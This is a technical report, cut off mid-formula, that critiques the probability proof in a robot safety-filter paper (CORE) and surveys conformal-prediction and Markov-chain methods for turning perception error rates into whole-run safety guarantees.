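The proof depends on the claim that if E[X_t] is at most ηc/ℓ at every time t, then the probability that X ever reaches c/ℓ is at most η. This is false unless X has some further property, such as being a supermartingale.

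A simple process shows the problem. Take c = 1, ℓ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, so that the expected value must not exceed 1. At every step, independently of the past, let X be 10 with probability 0.0775 and 0.244 otherwise. These values correspond to entering an unsafe region and to being four metres from one. The expected value is 0.0775 × 10 + 0.9225 × 0.244 = 1 at every step, so the process meets the theorem's condition. The probability that it has reached 10 at least once is:

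| Steps | Probability of having entered an unsafe region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 30 | 91% |

A robot that passes a new hazard at every step and has a 7.75% chance of failing to detect each one would behave like this. Ville's inequality does not apply, because whenever X is 0.244, its expected next value is 1, about four times as high.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a psychologist who makes the same mistake by computing a p-value after every few subjects and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05. The risk of a false positive is 5% at any fixed number of subjects, but a psychologist who can keep adding subjects will typically get one eventually.

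Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, also start from a condition on an expected value at each step, but draw a weaker conclusion. From any safe state, the condition limits the probability that the next step is unsafe to p, so the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least (1 − p)ᴴ. To guarantee a total risk of at most 10% over 100 steps, p has to be about 0.1%.

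Extending a local property to a whole run has caused errors in this field before. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023) identifies a flaw in an earlier proof, which used induction to establish a property on successive time intervals. Those intervals need not cover all of time, so the property need not hold for all of time.

### The paper's answer

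Ravichandran and colleagues address the missing property in a footnote to CORE's proof. They write that they do not necessarily guarantee the supermartingale condition when X is below the ceiling ηc/ℓ, but that the controllers from their optimization satisfy it. They add that one may let X grow when it is far below the ceiling, and that the process is then an e-process, for which Ville's inequality also holds.

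An e-process is a non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only what has happened so far, such as "stop at the first entry into an unsafe region". Dividing X by its ceiling puts it on this scale. The theorem's condition, however, covers only fixed times. The jumping process, for example, has an expected value of 1 at any fixed step, but if we stop it when it first reaches 10, its value is 10 with certainty.

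The paper does not prove that X has this property at every stopping time, and doing so would amount to proving the theorem. X equals c/ℓ at the first entry into an unsafe region, so bounding its expected value at that time by ηc/ℓ immediately bounds the probability of entry by η. Ramdas and Wang also show the converse for statistical tests, that any test whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α can be written as an e-process that crosses 1/α. Some suitable e-process therefore exists whenever the safety bound is true, and calling X an e-process is no evidence for the bound. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) criticises a similar circularity in work on barrier functions, where safety is in effect assumed because nobody verifies the hypotheses of a correct safety theorem.

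If X may rise, the rises have to be counted. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, prove the corresponding bound for processes that tend to increase. The probability of reaching λ within N steps is at most

(E[X₀] + A)/λ,

where A is the sum of the expected rises up to the moment when the process reaches λ. If the jumping process starts at 0.244, A is about 5.4 after ten steps. The bound is then 56%, very close to the true 55%.

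The footnote's other argument relies on the optimized controllers. They are optimized for the worst case, in which the robot drives straight at an undetected region from distance D at full speed. The optimization limits the speed so that the robot gets a certain number of readings on the way. In the paper's certificate, D is four metres and the robot gets three readings, which the formula places at 4, 2.67 and 1.33 metres if the reading at the start counts. Each reading misses the region with probability 0.25.

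This rule does not make X a supermartingale either. At 1.33 metres, X is 0.70. If the last reading misses, the robot enters the region and X becomes 10, so the expected next value is at least 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The footnote's exception applies whenever X is below 1, which is true at every distance greater than 0.9 metres, including the distances of all three readings.

The speed rule does limit the risk from a single region. The robot can enter the region undetected only if all three readings miss it. This has probability 0.25³ = 0.0156 if 75% is a valid detection rate for each reading, whatever happened before. This argument does not need Ville's inequality. The union bound adds 0.0156 for each region, giving 9.4% for six regions and 10.9% for seven. Three readings per region are therefore enough for a control risk of 10% on journeys that pass at most six regions, but not on journeys of unlimited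 length.

### Readings that fail together

The figure of 0.0156 also holds only if the detection probability is at least 75% even when the previous readings have missed the same region. Suppose instead that the first reading misses a region with probability 0.25, and each reading after a miss misses it again with probability q. The probability of three misses is then 0.25q², which is below 10% for one region only if q is below 0.63. If a missed sign has a 70% chance of being missed again, the risk from that one sign is 12%.

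Whether misses repeat depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, describe a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. If rain disturbs the sensor, they treat the errors as independent given that it is raining, but if the other vehicle's surface reflects badly, the problem is present in every frame. A wet-floor sign that is partly hidden or has an unusual design resembles the second case.

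Tests on vision-language models also suggest that errors repeat. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to trace wires in circuit diagrams and list the coloured dots on each one, running every model three times on the same 354 wires. GPT-5.4 jumped to a neighbouring wire in about 92 cases per run, with a standard deviation of only 2 across the runs. If every wire had been equally likely to cause a jump, independently in each run, the number would typically have varied about three times as much. The other five models in this comparison were similarly steady. This suggests that the same wires tended to cause errors each time, although the totals do not show which wires they were. Tracing wires is a different task from recognising hazards, and CORE's robot moves about a metre between readings, so it gets a somewhat different view each time. Still, asking a model again about the same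 image does not seem to produce an independent answer.

Misses also persist for detectors that look at changing scenes. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise from a laser-based detector's internal activity when the detector was missing a road user. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor ranked them correctly 69% of the time. It did almost as well for misses 1.5 seconds ahead, and scored 67% for misses 2.5 seconds ahead. They note that long-lasting errors may explain part of this. Such persistence would be harmless for a monitor, but multiplying CORE's miss probabilities assumes there is none.

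In simulations of a car following another vehicle, Piazzoni and colleagues (2020) found in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that the length of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the average detection rate did. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

CORE recommends a lower m to cover such correlation. In its certificate, however, the reduction from 85% to 75% comes from taking a lower bound on the measured detection rate. The only further reduction is a slight decrease in m with distance, so nothing is left to cover correlation.

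### The certificate in numbers

The calculation starts with the language model's measured success rate of 85% on unsafe regions. Ravichandran and colleagues replace it with a high-probability lower bound of 75% and set

m(r) = 0.75 − εr/D,

where ε is a small number. If the 85% came from 100 independent images, a true rate of 75% would produce a result at least this good with probability of about 1%. That is roughly the size of the missing calibration risk α. The test also covers only the language model's answers, although a region gets onto the map only if the segmentation and the depth measurement work too.

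Speed and latency determine the number of readings. At 0.35 metres per second and about 3 seconds per reading, the robot travels 1.05 metres between readings, so three full intervals fit into D = 4 metres. In the paper's own tests, latency was 4.1 seconds for this model and 5.2 seconds for all three stages together. At either latency, only two full intervals fit.

For k readings, the paper's speed rule requires that

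Σ X(rᵢ)·P(first detection at rᵢ) + R·c/ℓ ≤ c(δ − γ)/ℓ.

The sum runs over the distances rᵢ at which the robot may first detect the region after its starting point, and X(rᵢ) is the value of X there. Here R is a remainder term, which the paper describes as the probability of entering the unsafe region directly but does not define by a formula. The natural reading is that R is the probability that every reading misses. With c = 1, ℓ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0, the right side is 1. For very small ε, the left side depends on which readings count:

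| Readings that count | R | Left side (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| at 4, 2.67 and 1.33 m | 0.0156 | 0.26 |
| at 2.67 and 1.33 m, because m is zero at distance D | 0.0625 | 1.03 |
| at 4 and 2 m, because latency is above 4 s | 0.0625 | 0.71 |

With all three readings, the certificate passes easily. It narrowly fails with the published constants if we assume, as the proof does, that nothing is detectable at distance D. Choosing ℓ = 0.01 would make it pass again. As ℓ shrinks, the sum becomes negligible and the condition approaches R ≤ δ − γ, so the result depends mainly on the probability of missing a hazard in every reading.

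The paper also has a version of the rule in which the robot stops and takes several readings from one place. That version relies on m falling with distance, and m is so flat here that further readings would add almost nothing. The certificate uses the driving version, which also avoids stop-and-go motion.

The implementation also departs from the calculation by discarding measurements closer than 3 metres, because nearby objects block the camera's view, and those beyond 7 metres, because depth estimates get worse. If an unsafe region extends only slightly beyond its object, two of the three readings in the table's first row fall into the discarded range. When a sign comes into view at 7 metres, the robot can still take useful readings over about four metres, but a sign that first appears at 4 metres, around a corner, may get only one reading.

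The paper gives two different values for γ. In the main text, γ is a third of the total risk, so δ = 0.1 means a measurement risk of 0.033 and a control risk of 0.067. The appendix computes the certificate with γ = 0. This assumes that the 75% detection rate holds in every context, which the paper itself calls "not conservative".

They also consider a robust alternative in which perception fails completely in a quarter of contexts and works almost perfectly in the rest. Then γ = δ = 0.25, and the guarantee drops from 90% to 75% of journeys. A 75% detection rate can therefore support either guarantee, depending on whether misses vary from reading to reading or from building to building.

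The division in the main text would leave enough control risk, since the left side, 0.26, is also below the new limit of 0.67. Evidence for γ = 0.033 is still missing. To show with 95% confidence that at most one context in thirty is bad, engineers would need 89 randomly chosen contexts with no bad ones, and enough readings in each to estimate its detection rate. The 100 test images all came from the paper's own experimental set-up.

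### Simulation and hardware results

The simulated experiments used twelve tasks, each run five times, in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In six tasks, the planner's commands would have taken the robot into an unsafe region, and CORE had to prevent this. In the other six, the planned route was safe, and CORE had to let the robot complete it. The hardware experiments used a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory, with three tasks of each kind and five runs per task.

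Ravichandran and colleagues compare CORE with an "oracle" that receives the correct safety rules in advance, a version whose rules a language model writes before the start, and a filter that only avoids physical obstacles. They attribute each failure to wrong rules (context), wrong placement of regions (grounding) or the barrier function (enforcement):

| Method | All runs | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks | Context failures | Grounding failures | Enforcement failures |
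|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation, 60 runs** | | | | | | |
| CORE | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Oracle | 98.3% | 100% | 96.6% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Rules written in advance | 55.0% | 93.3% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 50.0% | 100% | 0% | all failures | 0% | 0% |
| **Hardware, 30 runs** | | | | | | |
| CORE | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 3.9% | 9.0% | 0% |
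| Obstacle avoidance only | 50.0% | 100% | 0% | all failures | 0% | 0% |

CORE failed in three of the 60 simulated runs. In two of them, the language model named the hazard too late. In one of these two, set in the hospital, it first listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out a wet-floor sign that was visible in the image. It recognised the sign in the other four runs of that task. In the third failure, noise in the depth measurement created a false obstacle that blocked a safe route.

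The paper presents the 93.3% success rate on unsafe tasks as empirical support for the 90% certificate. That rate comes from 30 short runs, each with a particular hazard that the planner steered towards, so it tests the risk per hazard. The runs cannot test the theorem's claim about journeys of any length, where the proof has its gap. On the real robot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 unsafe attempts, which is below 90%, but 15 runs are too few to contradict the certificate.

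Wrong rules caused most of the failures in simulation, but grounding errors caused most of those on hardware. The paper attributes one of the four hardware failures to the language model, which was too cautious and blocked a safe route, and the other three to misplaced regions and misdetected objects. The measurement function was calibrated only on the language model's answers, so it does not cover grounding errors. The barrier function caused no failures in either setting.

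## Calibrating perception for a whole run

An ordinary conformal bound covers the error in one reading, but a measurement-robust barrier function requires every error in a run to stay below its bound b. Engineers can cover the whole run either by adding up the risks of the individual readings or by calibrating on whole runs.

### Splitting the risk among the readings

The standard remedy is to divide the risk budget over time, so if a run has T readings and a total budget of δ, each reading gets δ/T. Perception can use the whole budget here because the control risk η of a measurement-robust barrier function is zero.

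This costs a lot of calibration data. With ε = δ/T, the minimum of (1−ε)/ε calibration errors for a finite bound becomes

n ≥ T/δ − 1.

For a total risk of 5%, the minimum grows as follows:

| Readings in a run | Risk allowed per reading | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 199 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1,999 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 19,999 |

With the minimum of 1,999 calibration errors, the conformal rule selects the largest, so a robot that takes 100 readings per run needs a margin as wide as that error. The errors should also come from separate runs. Readings taken moments apart in one building resemble each other, so 1,999 readings from 20 runs are not exchangeable with a reading from a new run.

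Planning among moving agents was an early use of conformal bounds in control. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues built these bounds into model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead. The robot has to predict where the other agents will go, and the score at each time is the largest prediction error over all agents, so one bound covers them all. Yang, Pappas and colleagues point out in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023) that this work accounts for errors in predicting motion but not in perception.

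*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score and writes out the sum over time. Its planner checks a path for collisions at a series of times. If the check at time t is valid with probability at least c_t, the probability that at least one check is invalid is at most the sum of the terms 1 − c_t. For k checks with the same confidence 1 − ε, this sum is kε. The paper illustrates its planner with 95% regions. At that level the sum reaches 1 at the 20th check, so the bound gives no guarantee for paths with 20 or more checks.

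To handle changing surroundings, Liang and colleagues also adjust the margin during the run, widening it after each miss and narrowing it otherwise. Under some regularity conditions, this keeps the long-run share of misses close to a chosen level. But at a level of 5%, the error still exceeds the margin in about one reading in twenty, so the result does not limit the risk over a whole run.

### A guarantee that lasts until the next reading

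Yang and colleagues apply conformal prediction to perception. In their simulation, a small racing car has to stay between the walls of a corridor, and a neural network estimates its position and heading from 64 noisy laser distances. They lay a grid over the possible states and compute a conformal error bound at each grid point from repeated noisy measurements. Their overall bound b is the largest of these, plus an allowance for states between grid points. For the allowance, they assume that neither the measurements nor the network's output can change too quickly from one state to the next. At any given state, the network's error on a new measurement is then at most b with probability at least 1 − ε.

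The controller takes a reading, computes an input and holds that input until the next reading. The car moves in the meantime, so the old estimate gets less accurate. If the state changes by at most F per second, it stays within a distance Δ of the estimate for

(Δ − b)/F

seconds. The controller allows for an error of Δ and takes a new reading when this time is up. The main theorem states that the car stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε *until the next reading*. For a run with m readings, a further result gives (1 − ε)ᵐ.

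In the experiment, ε was 0.25, b was 0.34 and Δ was 0.35. The car's velocity can reach 1 in each of two directions, so F is at least √2, and the car needs a new reading at least every 7 milliseconds. A 30-second run therefore has more than 4,200 readings, but the guaranteed probability of safety falls below 6% after ten. The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs with the margin and in 16 of 100 without it, so the margin was effective in practice, although the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a complete run.

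A larger Δ would allow longer gaps between readings but require more clearance from the walls, and the corridor is only 1.5 units wide. With the published values, dividing a 5% risk limit for the whole run into equal shares would take about 85,000 measurements at every grid point, whereas the paper used 12,500 calibration points in total. Multiplying the probabilities instead of adding the risks hardly helps. For 100 readings and a total risk of 5%, the product formula lowers the minimum number of cases from 1,999 to 1,950, and it assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of earlier noise.

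Some papers leave out the step from one reading to a whole run. Dong, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, fit an ellipse to the sensor data for each obstacle and enlarge it so that it covers the obstacle's true points with probability 95%. Their safety theorem guarantees, without stating a probability, that the robot always stays in the safe set. It assumes that the enlarged ellipses always contain the obstacles, but the 95% applies to one reading of one obstacle. In simulation, 96.1% of trials succeeded, compared with 90.7% without the enlargement. The 5,000 calibration cases would have been enough to divide a 5% risk among 250 obstacle readings, though the ellipses would probably have had to grow by more than the paper's 16% per axis.

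### Scoring a run by its worst error

Treating each whole run as one calibration case, with the largest error in that run as its score, removes the need to sum failure probabilities over time. Suppose the wet-floor robot's 19 errors were the largest errors on 19 separate journeys. The conformal rule again gives 41 centimetres, but now the largest error on a new journey, and therefore every error on it, stays within this bound with probability at least 90%.

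The readings within a journey may depend on one another in any way, because only the journeys have to be exchangeable. For a total risk of 5%, 19 journeys are enough to give a finite bound, however many readings each contains.

Whole-run calibration helps most when errors cluster. Suppose position errors are always 60 centimetres in 4% of buildings and never exceed 20 centimetres in the rest. A margin of 20 centimetres then fails on 4% of journeys, which is within a budget of 5%, so whole-run calibration can select it if there are enough data. Splitting the budget equally over 100 readings would require a margin of 60 centimetres, because each reading's error has a 4% chance of exceeding 20 centimetres and the split allows only 0.05%.

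With plenty of data, whole-run calibration never needs a wider margin than the union bound does when every reading gets the same margin, even if errors do not cluster. This is because the probability that the largest error exceeds a margin is at most the sum of the probabilities that each individual error exceeds it. The union bound can be better if some readings are much harder than others, because it allows a different margin for each. With a worst-error score, engineers have to rescale the errors first so that the hardest readings do not determine the margin for all of them.

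Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, calibrate on whole runs for agents that follow written directions through a building. At every step, the agent either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. The method replaces the agent's single choice with a set of plausible actions. Actions with lower probability under the agent's policy score higher, and the method divides each score by 2 − p, where p is the probability of the policy's most likely action. The same threshold therefore admits more actions when the policy is uncertain (low p). Each calibration run contributes one number, the correct action's highest score at any step. With probability at least 1 − ε, the sets on a new run then contain the correct action at every step.

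When Feliren and colleagues randomly split runs from the same pool 300 times, average coverage of whole runs was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. Calibrating for whole runs produces larger sets than calibrating step by step, because one difficult step determines the score of a whole run. For one policy and a 90% target, the average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7. In buildings absent from the calibration data, coverage of whole runs missed the target in five of six combinations of policy and dataset.

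An agent can also ask for help when its set is large. In a simulation with an assistant that always knew the right action, asking at 32% of steps raised the success rate from 71% to 91%. But help changes the agent's route and therefore what it sees next, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

A robot has the same problem if engineers widen its safety margin after calibration. It then passes obstacles at a greater distance and sees them from other angles, so its perception errors change too. This is closed-loop shift, a change in the situations the robot perceives that the controller causes by acting on perception's output. A worst-error score from recorded runs does not protect against this shift, because it covers only the places the old controller went.

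### Perceive with Confidence

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) deals with closed-loop shift by taking the worst error over all places where the robot could be, whether or not it goes there. Each calibration case is a whole environment, such as a furnished room.

The robot has to cross the room without hitting any chairs. A pre-trained network called 3DETR takes in data from a depth camera and outputs boxes around the chairs. Let A be the space inside the true boxes in a room, and let B_s be the space inside the boxes that the network predicts from state s. The score of the room is

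U = the smallest q such that A ⊆ B_s + Δ_q for every state s,

where B_s + Δ_q means that every predicted box grows by q on each side. U is therefore the largest inflation needed from any state. If the network misses a chair completely, a neighbouring box has to grow until it covers the chair. If a chair is visible but the network predicts no boxes at all, no inflation is enough, and the room's score is infinite.

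The conformal rule computes a single inflation q̂ from the scores of the calibration rooms, and the robot enlarges every predicted box by q̂. Proposition 1 states that, in a new room from the same distribution, the enlarged boxes contain all the chairs from every state with probability at least 1 − ε. This follows because the new room's score is at most q̂ exactly when an inflation of q̂ is enough from every state, and conformal prediction limits the probability of a higher score to ε. The argument does not depend on the robot's route.

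Yang and colleagues' bound holds with high probability for one new reading, whatever the state. Dixit and colleagues' bound has a high probability of holding at every state in the room at once, so the robot can take any number of readings there without adding to the risk.

The robot also uses this joint guarantee to shrink the enlarged boxes. After each reading, it treats space as occupied only if that space lies inside the enlarged boxes from every reading so far. If every set of boxes contains all the chairs, so does their overlap. This filter would be dangerous if the guarantee held only for each reading separately, because a single bad reading could permanently erase a chair from the map.

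Proposition 2 extends the guarantee to the robot's behaviour. A planner is safe in the required sense if it never leaves known free space and never enters a state from which a collision is unavoidable. The score counts only chairs visible from each state, and the planner avoids hidden ones by staying out of areas the robot has not yet seen. A safe planner can cause a collision only if the enlarged boxes fail to contain a chair, so the probability of a collision is also at most ε. In this report's terms, the control risk η is zero, and ε is the measurement risk γ. Engineers can replace or retune the planner without a new calibration, as long as it remains safe in this sense.

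(The printed proof of Proposition 2 counts a misdetection only if the obstacles lie entirely within the supposed free space. The argument works with the definition from Proposition 1, which counts any part of an obstacle outside the boxes.)

To guard against an unlucky set of calibration rooms, Dixit and colleagues choose a stricter quantile, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence over the draw of the rooms. With 400 rooms and ε = 0.15, this means using the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. Adding the calibration risk α = 0.01 to ε gives a total risk of at most 0.16. For the same inflation, counting ranks gives a tighter bound on the average risk over calibration sets, 44/401 or about 11%.

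### Tests in simulated and real rooms

Dixit and colleagues calibrated on 400 simulated rooms, each 8 by 8 metres with one to five chairs, and tested on 100 new ones. They compared their method with a baseline that also uses conformal prediction but averages the misdetection rate over rooms and states. With a target of 85%, the baseline inflated each box by only 0.05 metres, compared with 0.75 metres for the worst-case score. To test closed-loop shift, they also changed how strongly the planner weighs the remaining distance to the goal:

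| Method | Planner's weight on remaining distance | Rooms with a misdetection | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged baseline | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged baseline | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Perceive with Confidence | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Perceive with Confidence | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The baseline's bound covers 85% of views, but a robot that looks many times will almost certainly encounter some of the other 15%. Changing the planner moved the robot's states further from the calibration states and raised the baseline's misdetection rate. According to the paper's main text, the baseline's collisions also increase with the shift, but in these results they fell from 14% to 2%. A misdetection leads to a collision only if the planner's route passes through the missed part of a chair, so collisions can fall even when misdetections rise.

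The amount of calibration data strongly affects the inflation. In another test, Dixit and colleagues used part of the 400 rooms to fine-tune the detector and the rest for calibration. With an equal split, the inflation was 0.64 metres, and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With only 100 rooms for calibration, the inflation rose to 0.93 metres, and the robot reached its goal in 76%. At 99% confidence, the rule has to use the 94th smallest of 100 scores, so a few difficult rooms can greatly affect the inflation.

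In the hardware test, a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot crossed a real room with 30 different layouts of four to eight chairs, once with each method. Perceive with Confidence inflated the boxes by 0.73 metres on each side, and the baseline inflated them by 0.02 metres. The larger inflation makes a box half a metre wide almost two metres wide, and it left only 0.4 metres of free space in the narrowest passages, which were about 1.8 metres across. The robot still found its way through, with path lengths similar to the baseline's.

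Perceive with Confidence kept the robot safe in 27 of 30 trials (90%), above the 85% target. The baseline had a misdetection in every trial and a collision in 15. This difference is large, but 30 trials are too few to confirm the 85% guarantee, since 27 safe trials are also compatible with a true rate of about 76%. The guarantee also did not strictly apply to these layouts, because they had more chairs than the calibration rooms, so the result is evidence that the method can tolerate some change in the environment.

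The paper did not test the δ/T split. The robot replanned every second for up to 60 seconds, so a run had up to 60 readings. For a total risk of 15%, the split needs at least 60/0.15 − 1 = 399 calibration cases, so one reading from each of the 400 rooms would have been just enough. But the bound would hold only for readings from states distributed like the calibration states, so closed-loop shift could still invalidate it.

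### Moving obstacles and states between the samples

Perceive with Confidence assumes that obstacles do not move, because otherwise it would not make sense to combine boxes from different times. If a person walks through the room, for example, the overlap of earlier and later boxes may not contain the person.

The method also replaces "every state" with a fixed set of 2,000 sampled positions, which would be about 18 centimetres apart if spread evenly over the room. Dixit and colleagues argue that any planner could use the same set, but a real robot also takes readings between sampled positions. Yang and colleagues allow for these gaps using a bound on how quickly the error can change, whereas Perceive with Confidence makes no such allowance. Dean and Recht's example of a perception map that is wrong at a single point shows that sampling can miss an important error. This is less of a concern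 if nearby views give similar boxes, which the tests suggest but do not prove.

The theory makes a similar assumption about sensor noise. It treats the sensor's output as fixed once the room and the robot's state are known, and counts random noise as part of the room. Noise at nearby positions can be correlated in any way, but a second reading from the same position has to match the first. Noise that changes over time would require taking the worst case over times as well as positions.

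With a worst-case score, the calculation no longer depends on the number of readings, but a small risk still requires many environments. Each calibration case is now a whole room, so a risk of 0.1% requires 999 rooms, or 4,603 for 99% confidence in the calibration. For each room, engineers need the true positions of all obstacles and the detector's output from every sampled state. Dixit and colleagues reduced this work by calibrating in simulation with computer models of real furniture.

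### Calibrating a map with labels

Boxes are enough if the robot only has to avoid collisions, but the required distance often depends on what an object is. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies worst-case calibration to a map that labels every grid cell. In the paper's simulated outdoor scenes, the robot has to stay 4 metres away from a person, 2 metres from a truck, 1 metre from a car and half a metre from a tree. If the mapping software labels a person behind a tree as "tree", the robot may come within half a metre of that person.

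The software gives each cell a probability for every label and updates it as the robot moves. The error in a cell is 1 minus the probability of its true label. The score of an environment is the largest such error over all observed cells, all times and all paths the robot could take. From the calibration scores, the conformal rule produces a threshold ŝ, and each cell gets a set of all labels whose probability is at least 1 − ŝ. The planner then uses the label in the set that requires the greatest distance. For the person behind the tree, the set contained "tree", "person" and "free space", so the robot kept 4 metres away. If no path to the goal satisfies all these distances, the robot explores to reduce the uncertainty.

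With the chosen probability, all label sets contain the true labels throughout the run, whichever path the robot takes. The robot then completes its task safely with at least that probability, provided that its sensor covers all directions and exploration eventually opens up a path.

Since nobody can test all paths, Sundarsingh and colleagues approximated the score with ten paths in each of 50 environments. They aimed for 90% confidence over the draw of the calibration data, which for a 95% target means using the largest of the 50 scores. They compared the method with a planner that treats the software's probabilities as correct, using 61 test environments:

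| Target | Calibrated: all labels covered | Calibrated: task completed safely | Uncalibrated: all labels covered | Uncalibrated: task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 58.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 41.7% | 76.7% |
| 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 35.0% | 75.0% |

A planner that used the most likely label completed 65.6% of its tasks safely. Its paths averaged 49 metres, compared with 70 to 75 metres for the calibrated planner, so the extra safety made the robot travel about 50% farther. The calibrated planner completed its tasks more often than its maps were fully correct, because a wrong label matters only if the robot passes close to that cell.

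The label coverage of 93.4% is slightly below the 95% target. The shortfall could be due to chance, with 61 environments, or to using only ten paths. Sundarsingh and colleagues repeated the 90% test with 1, 5 and 20 calibration paths, and coverage stayed between 88% and 90%. They warn that this stability may not hold elsewhere, since the theorem requires the maximum over all paths.

This guarantee covers wrong labels but not objects that the sensor fails to register, such as a wet-floor sign that never appears on the map. If a cell within range returns no measurement, the planner treats it as free space. Sundarsingh and colleagues assume that this never happens to an occupied cell.

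## Modelling perception errors state by state

A worst-error score counts a run as lost if any error exceeds the bound, even a harmless one, such as a wrong label on a part of the map that the robot never approaches. A single measurement risk γ does not distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones, because it does not record in which states perception errs, what it reports instead, or how the controller responds. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, make a related objection to proofs that rest on a contract for perception, such as a fixed error bound. If perception breaks the contract, the proof gives no probability of safety. They instead measure how often perception gives each output in each state, then calculate from the system's dynamics how often the errors lead to failure.

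### From a confusion matrix to a model of the system

The main example is TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing uses in an experimental taxiing system. It estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. Five ranges for position and three for heading give 15 ordinary states. One more state represents failure, where the aircraft has strayed too far from the centreline.

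A confusion matrix has a row for each true state and a column for each state the network can report, and each cell counts the images with that combination. When the aircraft was on the centreline and heading straight, the network was right on 964 bright images and reported a heading error to one side on 44. On dark images, it was right on 499 and reported the same error on 621.

Dividing each count by its row total gives Z(o | s), the estimated probability that perception reports o when the true state is s. Because the controller's response to each report and the resulting motion are known, the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum of Z(o | s) over all reports o that make the controller steer from s to s′. The whole system is then a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A model checker such as PRISM can then compute the probability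 of reaching the failure state within a given number of steps.

Suppose an aircraft can be in the centre, at the side or off the taxiway, and each reading is wrong with probability 10%. After a correct reading the aircraft is in the centre at the next step, and after a wrong one it is one place further out. Over 20 steps, the probability of at least one wrong reading is 88%, and the union bound gives 20 × 0.1 = 2, which is useless. But the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after two wrong readings in a row, and the probability of that, calculated from the Markov chain, is 16%. If readings at the side are wrong only 1% of the time, the overall share of wrong readings falls only from 10% to about 9%, but the risk of leaving the taxiway falls to 1.7%.

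The calculation assumes that, in a given state, each reading is independent of the earlier readings. If one wrong reading always led to another, the risk in the first version of the example would be 86% instead of 16%. A bound that uses a single γ for the whole run doesn't need this assumption. CORE's detection probability m(r) is a simple table of the same kind, with distance as the state and a missed region as the only error, and it has the same weakness.

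### An interval for every entry

The entries of a confusion matrix are estimates from a limited number of images. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal replace each estimate with a confidence interval and use the intervals to build a shield, a runtime filter that blocks actions it cannot show to be safe enough. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that cannot see the true state and must act on observations whose probabilities depend on that state.

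The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals. Suppose the network reported o on k of the n images from state s, and the interval for this entry may miss the true probability with probability at most α₁. The lower end is the probability of reporting o at which a count of k or more has probability α₁/2, which is the α₁/2 quantile of a Beta(k, n−k+1) distribution. The upper end is the probability at which a count of k or less has probability α₁/2, which is the 1−α₁/2 quantile of a Beta(k+1, n−k) distribution. These intervals are wider than some alternatives, but they achieve at least the stated confidence for every sample size, which the union bound requires.

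TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 outputs, so the table has 256 entries. For 95% confidence that all 256 intervals are right, their individual risks of error must add up to at most α = 0.05, which allows about 0.0002 for each. This sum limits the risk of error from the calibration data, so it does not grow with the length of a run. Dividing the risk among 256 intervals also widens each one less than that number suggests. For a count of 85 in 100, the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.91 at a risk of 0.05, and from 0.68 to 0.95 at a risk of 0.0002.

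Scarbro and Mangal explain that the union bound is loose here because all 16 intervals for one state come from the same images. If the sample contains too many reports of one kind, it contains too few of the others, so the intervals tend to fail together. Assuming independence would raise each interval's share of the risk by less than 3%. Even if the 16 intervals for each state always failed together, leaving 16 terms in the sum, each interval would shrink by only about a fifth.

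### A set of possible beliefs

The design starts from a shield for perfect perception, which lists the permitted actions for every true state. Since the aircraft does not know its true state, the runtime shield works with a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. After action a and output o, the new probability of state s′ is proportional to

Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

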